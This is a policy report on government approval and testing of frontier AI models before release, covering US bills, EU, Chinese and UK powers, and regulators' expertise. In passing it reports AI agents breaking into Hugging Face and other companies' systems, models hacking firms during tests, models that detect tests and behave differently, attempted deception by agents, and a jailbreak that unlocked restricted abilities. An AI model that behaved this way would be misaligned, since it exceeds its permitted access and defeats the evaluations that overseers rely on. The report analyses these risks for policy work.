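In early December, news reports described a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a weekly briefing from the news site Transformer, said the Force had "set" the deadline. The White House's own wording, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), is softer and says the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also agreed to announce, by the same deadline, a process for checking that their models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee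 of each board review compliance.

These commitments have dates, which makes it easier to see whether a company has kept them. The published terms do not give the auditor a say over releases, and they let each company choose its own auditor. A developer could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next day, before the auditor had looked at it. The commitments also cover only the six companies that signed. Microsoft and Amazon have published their own safety frameworks but did not sign.

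### Does the United States already have approval?

Hashim and colleagues go further in the same briefing, describing the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model's release, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If they are right, Congress is only debating whether to put existing practice into law.

The government got Fable 5 withdrawn, held back GPT-5.6 by asking, and made Anthropic's return conditional on cooperation over future models. A developer that has seen this will want to know that officials have no objection before it launches anything. Companies often treat a regulator's informal requests as orders when the regulator can hurt them in other ways, and the government is also a large potential customer for developers' models.

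In the United States today, a developer may release a model unless officials intervene. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing a licence, and the Commerce Department had to find a legal argument and send a letter to stop it. Under approval regulation, a model stays unreleased until the authority approves it, so officials who are short of staff or undecided would hold up every release.

Current practice is also narrower than approval. The executive order covers models based on their hacking abilities, and the Fable 5 dispute was about hacking too. Nothing comparable has happened over a model that might help someone make a biological virus, although officials could presumably try an export letter in that case too.

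The American arrangement is better described as an informal veto. The government has used it openly against one released model and, in a milder form, against one awaiting its full launch. For developers, this can be worse than a formal approval requirement. A licensing statute would normally state what a company has to prove, give it a decision with reasons, and let it appeal, whereas Anthropic got a late-afternoon letter with no technical details. The company says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. That warning is self-interested but hard to dispute, since no developer claims to have safeguards that resist every jailbreak.

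The public also learns less from an informal veto, because officials do not have to publish a standard or explain why they stopped one model and let another through. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. No one has shown that this was the motive, but the government cannot rebut the suspicion with a secret letter that states no reasons. Enacting the MONITOR Act would therefore change a great deal, because it would replace a threat that officials may or may not carry out with a duty on every covered developer.

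### The European Union

Unlike the US government, the European Commission has a statute that sets out its powers over general-purpose models step by step. It has been able to use those powers, through the EU AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

The Commission would usually start a case by requesting information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access through its normal software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then order corrections or a recall under Article 93, but it can order the provider to reduce a serious risk only after an evaluation has substantiated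 that risk. Before the Commission orders any of these measures, its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for refusing any of this or for supplying misleading information. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the amount.

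The EU AI Act is much clearer than an export letter, but it was written mainly for models on the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. But the duty to notify the Commission about a large model can apply before training, and the Code of Practice covers development as well as release. The Commission may therefore know about an unreleased model and have the developer's safety framework, yet face a legal challenge if it demands to test the model or tries to stop its training. The courts have not settled how these provisions interact.

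The European Commission has no formal right to approve a model before its release, but it can still influence a developer that wants to sell in Europe. If the Commission's AI Office warns that a model's safeguards look inadequate, the developer can release the model anyway, but risks a large fine and an order to withdraw it. The developer's duty to justify the release applies from the model's first day on the market.

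The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The Act does not require it to announce a demand for information or a structured dialogue, so the early stages of a case can happen without the public knowing. A fine or forced withdrawal can come only after several of these steps, so one by December would have been unusually quick.

### China

Chinese law comes closest to requiring permission before a public launch. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although the measures call this a filing, it works as approval in practice. Officials review the application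 and can test the model themselves, and providers wait for the registration before they launch.

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a provider that wants to be registered has little reason to ignore it. It covers the safety of training data and of the model's answers, as well as measures such as complaint handling. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes promoting terrorism and violence as well as inciting subversion of the state.

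The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that shows how the tests work. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also builds a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of 500 harmless questions, so a provider cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

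China's registration tests check whether a model's safeguards stop it from giving forbidden answers, but not what the model could do if someone got round those safeguards. They would not show whether a model can take over a corporate network in 32 steps or guide a novice through producing a virus. A provider could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for working instructions for a weapon. China's national guidance on AI safety does discuss loss of control and misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but the registration tests set no measured threshold for these risks.

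China's measures also exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there, so they do not cover internal use, and a company could serve customers abroad first. China has the strongest power to block a launch but uses it mainly against hazards other than the ones in this debate. Still, its regulator already has a procedure for refusing approval and is used to doing so. It could add tests for hacking or biology to the standard far more easily than the United States could set up a licensing office.

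### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced testers anywhere but almost no legal power. It is part of a government department, and no statute entitles it to see a model, require a change or delay a release. Developers often give it access voluntarily, as they did for tests of Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The institute can publish its findings, which gives developers some reason to fix problems first.

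Testing by agreement works as long as developers find it useful. A company that expected a bad result could decline or offer only a few days, and the institute could do little except report that it had not tested the model. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still tests by agreement.

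Britain's access to AI models also depends on other governments' decisions. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June, British users lost access along with everyone else, regardless of what their own government's testers thought of the model. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. A government can want the power to block dangerous models and also worry that an ally will cut off a model that its hospitals and companies rely on.

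### Who may test and who may block

| | Who may test | Who may block | When | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, voluntary testing | CAISI and other federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners under the order; as agreed with CAISI | Agreements with companies; Executive Order 14409 |
| United States, export controls | No testing power | The Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | Before or after release | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations; doubtful for access over the internet |
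| California | Nobody; developers report their own assessments | Nobody; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Report due by release | SB 53 |
| European Union | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, by ordering a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Mainly once the model is on the market | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 |
| China | The provider; the internet regulator can check | The internet regulator, by withholding registration | Before a public launch in mainland China | Interim measures on generative AI of 2023 |
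| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Whenever the developer allows | No specific statute |

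## Would approval before release, as for medicines, work for AI?

An American company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug. Several members of Congress want a similar rule for frontier models. A formal decision on every covered model would replace the informal veto that the Trump administration used in June.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked what makes approval work for medicines and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. They concluded that the conditions might not exist yet, but that governments could create them over time, as they had for medicines over most of a century. Events in 2026 provide new evidence on each condition.

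### Tests and a veto

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator makes a company test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. The regulator needs both powers, because without the power to refuse it could not act on what it learned from the tests, and without the tests it would have to decide knowing little about the product.

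The combination also changes how companies behave long before the regulator decides. A company would usually launch on less evidence than the regulator wants, so it tests more than it otherwise would, and those tests cost it more than the regulator's decision does. The newest medicines also earn the most money, so even a rich company needs the goodwill of the regulator that will judge its next one. The incentive to keep that goodwill should be at least as strong in AI, where developers replace their best models within months. To get Fable 5 back on the market in June, Anthropic promised to cooperate with the government on future models, although no statute required it to.

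Supporters of approval sometimes cite precedents that do not involve it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Reactors do need a licence, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and can sell them without waiting for an official decision.

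### Which of the FDA's conditions hold for AI

The FDA approves a particular molecule. A tablet sold ten years later contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials, so the agency can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But an AI developer can change what a model does with further training, new tools or different safeguards, so a report about one version may not apply to the next. An approval office might have accepted Fable 5 and refused Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. By one account, a jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the abilities for which the office might have refused Mythos 5.

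Some bills in Congress would require another review after a substantial change to a model, so someone has to define "substantial." The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write the criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A broad definition would send every update back for review, while a narrow one would let a developer add dangerous abilities in small steps without another review.

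Regulators also need to know which companies to supervise. This is fairly easy for now because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, who would find it harder to do the tests and paperwork. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also make it more dangerous, and they often know too little about it to test it properly.

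It's hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret, because insurers pay only for products they recognise. A frontier training run is also hard to hide from the data centre's owner. But a medicine that fails its trials does little harm if it is never sold, whereas an unreleased model can be stolen or do damage by itself. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems, but did not know whose they were. OpenAI said five days later that they were its own. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

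Because development itself carries risks, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for earlier steps, such as starting a large training run or operating a data centre that trains regulated models.

Drug trials are hard to conceal because companies register a molecule with the FDA before they give it to people, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trials. An AI developer tests models on its own servers and can withhold an embarrassing result. Even the FDA loses some of its influence once a medicine is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI office that accepted such promises would do worse, because a model is obsolete after five years.

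The hardest condition for AI to meet is that tests can measure the risk. The FDA knows roughly what to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, and doctors have measured liver damage for decades. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably reveal a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, and evaluators could run a model 3,000 times far more cheaply. But a model may detect a test and behave differently, which a patient's liver does not do. Trial patients also resemble the people who will take the medicine, while nobody has a comparable sample of future attackers.

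Testers can also leave out the scenario that matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The UK AI Security Institute likewise did not expect the deception that its agents attempted in July 2026.

The FDA partly solves the problem of outcomes that take too long to measure by approving many medicines on "surrogate endpoints", such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An AI's success in hacking a simulated corporate network could be a surrogate endpoint, once someone has shown that it predicts success against defended systems. Questions answered at a computer are the obvious surrogate in biology but seem a poor one, because AI helped novices far more with the questions than in the laboratory.

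After a medicine is approved, doctors, pharmacists, insurers and courts also control how people use it. AI has few such institutions, although liability laws and professional auditors could provide some of that control.

Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement against American developers looks easier than it did in 2024, since one letter from the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market the same day. The indicators have improved for hacking, but for biology and for models that escape control, an approval office would still have to rely heavily on judgement.

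### Preparing before an application arrives

Other regulators have found ways to prepare for products that nobody has submitted yet. In January 2019, Congress told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a rule for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. The existing requirements were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, but companies were designing reactors cooled by molten salt, gas or liquid metal. The new rule, called Part 53, sets safety results that any reactor design must achieve and lets the applicant show how its design achieves them. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024, almost six years after Congress asked for the rule, and issued the final version in 2026.

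The NRC also talks to companies before they apply. Kairos Power, which wanted to build a test reactor called Hermes in Tennessee, sent the agency reports on subjects such as its molten-salt coolant, so NRC staff could settle some technical questions in advance. Kairos applied for a construction permit in 2021 and got it in December 2023. Such talks don't guarantee approval. Oklo also held them before it applied in March 2020 to build a small reactor, but the NRC denied the application in January 2022 because Oklo had not provided enough safety information.

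An AI regulator could copy the early talks between drug companies and medicines regulators more easily than the rule requiring approval before release. A developer could submit its plan for containing a model during training, or its method for testing the model's hacking skills, months before the model exists. Officials would then only have to check whether the developer had followed the plan or method, and review the results.

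The comparison with nuclear reactors fails because no one can calculate from a training plan whether an AI model will deceive people. Engineers understand the physics of reactors well enough to calculate how an unbuilt one will heat up and what would happen if a pump failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also took about two years to review the Hermes test reactor, and a frontier model would be out of date after a review that long.

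The FDA has a method for products that keep changing. Since December 2022, a statute has explicitly let it approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. For example, a manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan describes the change, sets out how the manufacturer will test it and which results are acceptable, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make that change without a new application.

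An AI regulator could use the same idea for updates to a frontier model. It might let a developer retrain an approved model as long as the model's measured hacking ability stays below a fixed level. This would spare both sides a full review of every update.

A manufacturer can describe in advance what retraining will do to a tumour detector, which will still have only one job, but further training of a general-purpose model can improve abilities the developer wasn't trying to improve. A pre-approved plan for changes that allowed "further training" could have let through the newer, more capable version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview without anyone noticing the difference. The developer would have to repeat the tests for every listed hazard after each change, and the plan would not protect against unlisted hazards.

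### What the bills would do

In September 2025, Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described a bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would forbid deploying an advanced model until it had met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy. By December 2026, there were several more detailed proposals.

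Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three they compare. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable when a model harms third parties through actions the developer did not intend.

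The SAFE draft would also let CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (called CAISI until this autumn), require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

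Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and sets no binding federal safety standards. In the version introduced in July, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development. But as Sexton points out, nobody would have to approve a model before its release. Broadband Breakfast reports that the July version would have barred states from adding certain duties for AI developers, and that the November revision would keep more protective state laws.

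Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

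Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

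The table compares the proposals. Hashim and colleagues give no review deadlines for the MONITOR and SAFE bills, so those cells have a dash. The last three cells for the FRONTIER Act describe the July version.

| | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Power to block | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Checks by independent verification organisations | — | Yes; no release without approval | The model presumably stays unreleased |
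| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | — | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous | — |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Checks by independent verification organisations | No review period; auditors have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by emergency order | Release goes ahead unless the Secretary acts |
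| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Access to the model; information on training, safety tests and release plans | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Reports by registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | No review period; evaluators have 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Yes, above the damage or casualty threshold | Release goes ahead unless a judge acts |

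These proposals also differ in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to satisfy the regulator to get approval, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge that serious harm was imminent. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. For example, the laboratory trial in biology did not settle whether AI helps novices make a virus. On that evidence, a cautious licensing office could refuse a model, but a judge would struggle to find an imminent risk.

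Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July that the White House was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. FINRA can discipline brokers because they generally have to be members to do business with the public. A similar body for AI could stop a release only if Congress made membership compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked a decision could leave.

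Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further. Under her framework, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not yet define "AI company".

The president could veto any of these bills. In September, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House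 and 67 in the Senate, so an override would need many Republican votes.

### If the deadline passes

The last column of the table may matter most, because a statute that gives officials a 60-day deadline also has to specify what happens if they miss it.

Suppose reviewers can examine eight models a year and developers submit 12. If models are approved automatically when reviewers miss the deadline, four a year go on sale without a completed review. If models must instead wait for a decision, the backlog grows by four a year, and the rule becomes in effect a ban that nobody voted for. After two years, eight models are waiting, and a new submission has to wait a year before its review begins.

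From 1938 to 1962, a company could generally sell a new medicine in the United States 60 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objected or extended the period. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait until the FDA approved its medicine.

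The American AI Security Act would start the same way, as would OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, which would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a requirement binds only to the extent that the agency can keep up with every release. An administration that disliked the law could undermine it without repealing it, by leaving posts empty and letting the deadlines pass.

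Under the opposite rule, a company can't release a model until the agency approves it, so an official who wants to punish the company can simply do nothing. The agency must give reasons for a refusal, which the company can challenge in court, but it doesn't have to give reasons for a delay. American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life.

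A legislature can set different rules for what happens when officials miss a review deadline. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the government can still order it to switch off access after release, so allowing release by default is a tolerable risk. If the developer wants to publish the weights, a mistake can't be undone, so release should require explicit approval. Congress could also allow a partial release when the deadline passes, for instance to companies that defend power grids and hospitals, while officials finish the review.

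Whichever rule applies, the review period should start only when the developer has provided everything officials need. Otherwise a developer could submit half the evidence and wait for the period to run out. Congress would also have to list the required evidence, because an agency that can keep asking for more can delay its decision indefinitely.

### The arguments against approval, and the replies

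Many people who want binding rules do not ask for a licence for every model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation. A company could comply with both without waiting for approval. Sexton, however, wants models to pass a mandatory review before release, because he thinks developers can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like.

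Opponents argue that requiring approval would make the United States lose its lead over China. American models would wait for review while Chinese developers released theirs, and foreign customers would build their businesses on whatever was available. A country with weaker rules might also attract laboratories and data centres. If Chinese models became the most capable, American rules would no longer apply to the most dangerous models, so opponents say the review would make the world less safe even if it worked perfectly in the United States.

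Approval can apply to every model offered in the United States, wherever its developer is based. A review also delays customers more than research, since the developer can keep training its next model. The government can use the model under review in the meantime. China makes its own developers wait for registration before a public launch. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, told reporters in September that Congress could add guardrails without harming the country's position in the AI race.

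Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries long regulated medicines more lightly than the United States did, but moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter. This is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because a medicine sold only in France can't hurt anyone in Ohio, whereas someone in France can use an AI model to attack an Ohio hospital.

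The reply is weakest for foreign models with published weights, because anyone can download them without the developer's help. Gottheimer has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices, but it would not affect private users. A 60-day review is probably a modest burden as long as American developers are well ahead. If the best downloadable models were only two months behind, the review would mostly delay American companies and provide very little protection.

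Another objection is that approval favours large companies. They can afford the tests and the lawyers, while a competitor with a better model may run out of money waiting for approval. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis strengthens this objection, because approval seems to work best in an industry with few firms. A regulator that finds five companies easier to supervise than 50 has little reason to help smaller competitors.

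Thresholds for compute and revenue reduce this problem by leaving small developers out, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise them by rule. But a small developer with a dangerous model would escape review. Congress could instead base the requirement on the model's abilities and have the government pay for small companies' tests. Large companies would still have some advantage, which is a real drawback of approval.

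The third objection is that politicians will use the power for other purposes. A president could hold up a model because its developer had criticised him, or approve a friend's model quickly. Sexton supports mandatory review, but he asks whether the administration would have issued the same order in June if someone had reported a jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability to Fable 5. He also warns that future administrations could use a formal power over releases as a weapon.

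But the informal veto already allows this kind of abuse, and a statute could at least require reasons, equal treatment and an appeal. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether federal courts should have a role when the government wants to block a model, and Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge. Having a judge decide would make political abuse harder, but judges would need time and technical advice, and some of the evidence would be classified.

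Private auditors offer less protection than they seem to. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would still decide whether to suspend a model after an auditor's warning. Developers would also pay the auditors, who might hesitate to issue a warning that could lose them a customer. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent.

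Finally, opponents say that an office can't sensibly approve models while tests are unreliable. It would block harmless models and let dangerous ones through, and its approval would reassure customers who ought to stay careful. Slow approval can also harm people by keeping useful products from them. Sexton mentions a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. Similarly, if approval delays an AI model that could find flaws in hospital software, attackers might find them first.

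Carpenter and Ezell take this objection further than most opponents do, but they do not conclude that approval must wait for perfect tests. The FDA's power to refuse approval let its officials insist on better experiments, and the methods improved along with the rules. The agency's powers also grew in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them once they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a medicine worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with reporting and audits and add approval as the tests improve. However, Carpenter and Ezell note that this gradual approach could fail badly if society cannot recover from the first serious accident.

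A legislature could avoid part of this problem by requiring approval only for hazards that officials can test for. It might start with hacking, where evaluators can watch a model attack a realistic network, and add biology once someone has shown which tests predict success in a laboratory. The certificate should name the hazards, model version and safeguards that officials examined, so that nobody takes it to mean that the model is safe in general. Officials would also need the power to withdraw approval, because a flaw may be discovered only after release, as happened with Fable 5.

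## How do regulators build the expertise to judge unreleased models?

A legislature can grant the power to refuse approval in one vote, but officials need to understand the evidence to use that power sensibly. In the spring of 2026, the US government had too few people who understood it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and financial officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, still had no access to the model.

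### What one review needs

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a virus. To check this, a testing body needs:

- hackers, virologists and other threat specialists, who know which steps usually defeat a real attacker
- engineers who build tests, connect the model to tools and get its best performance out of it
- staff with security clearances, who can use classified tests and compare the results with intelligence
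- computers secure enough to hold secret questions, and sometimes the model itself
- lawyers who negotiate access, protect trade secrets and draft decisions that a court will uphold

IFP explains that the engineers have to try many set-ups to find a model's highest ability, then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, gives the example of an AI agent booking a flight. If evaluators check only whether it booked the right one, they will miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

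All of this has to be in place before a model arrives, because the June executive order gives officials at most 30 days with a model and a security clearance alone usually takes longer. Tests can also become outdated quickly. In about a year, models went from failing all of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. This suggests that IFP is too optimistic in assuming that most tests can run for many years without major updates. On that assumption, a centre could hire many engineers at the start and move them to other work later, but a centre that has to keep replacing its tests needs them permanently.

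### American, British and European resources

Published figures for the US centre's budget differ. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sexton gives $15 million, citing IFP.

The $10 million and $15 million figures are both right, but only the larger one includes a loan. Congress provided "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. IFP adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal computer projects. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so $10 million is probably the better figure today. The loan also differs from an appropriation because the fund expects agencies to repay at least part of what they receive, as MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back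 $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) explains.

The loan also explains why estimates of the gap with Britain differ. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the UK institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is 8.6 times CAISI's $10 million without the loan and 5.7 times its $15 million with the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which counts the loan, says "almost six times".

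| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office's safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million; about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with the loan | About £66 million | — |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times the US centre's | About 40 |
| Leadership | Acting director | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | Permanent head since January 2026 |

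The sources give no separate budget for the EU unit, so that cell has a dash.

In October, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, nearly two years' worth of its current budget, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. American increases are less certain. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos Preview came out. A House bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre should get closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The federal government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December (The Vanguard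 USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)).

IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million would pay for all the centre's work under the administration's AI plan. It also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computers or contractors.

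These estimates vary a lot depending on how much computing power they include. IFP's percentages imply that about $6 million of the $84 million budget would go to computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A centre can test a model cheaply on the developer's servers, but the developer may then be able to see the questions, so the government would want to run classified tests on its own machines.

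The number of evaluations each body completes is harder to compare. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is only weak evidence of the quality of the US centre's work, since developers choose what to include. The centre employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

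The European Commission has the most legal power of the three but a small team to use it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit in late July. Days later, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a Politico report, gave 37. The AI Office as a whole has more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission, but they also promote research and innovation and supervise other parts of the AI Act. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. If these were new safety staff, the unit should have doubled. But it still had about 40 people in the autumn, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), so the 38 may have been the existing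 team.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow recruitment and pressure to hire from all the member states. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025. Bertuzzi reported at the time that the office also lacked a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The experts can advise on hard technical questions, but the unit's own staff have to run the cases.

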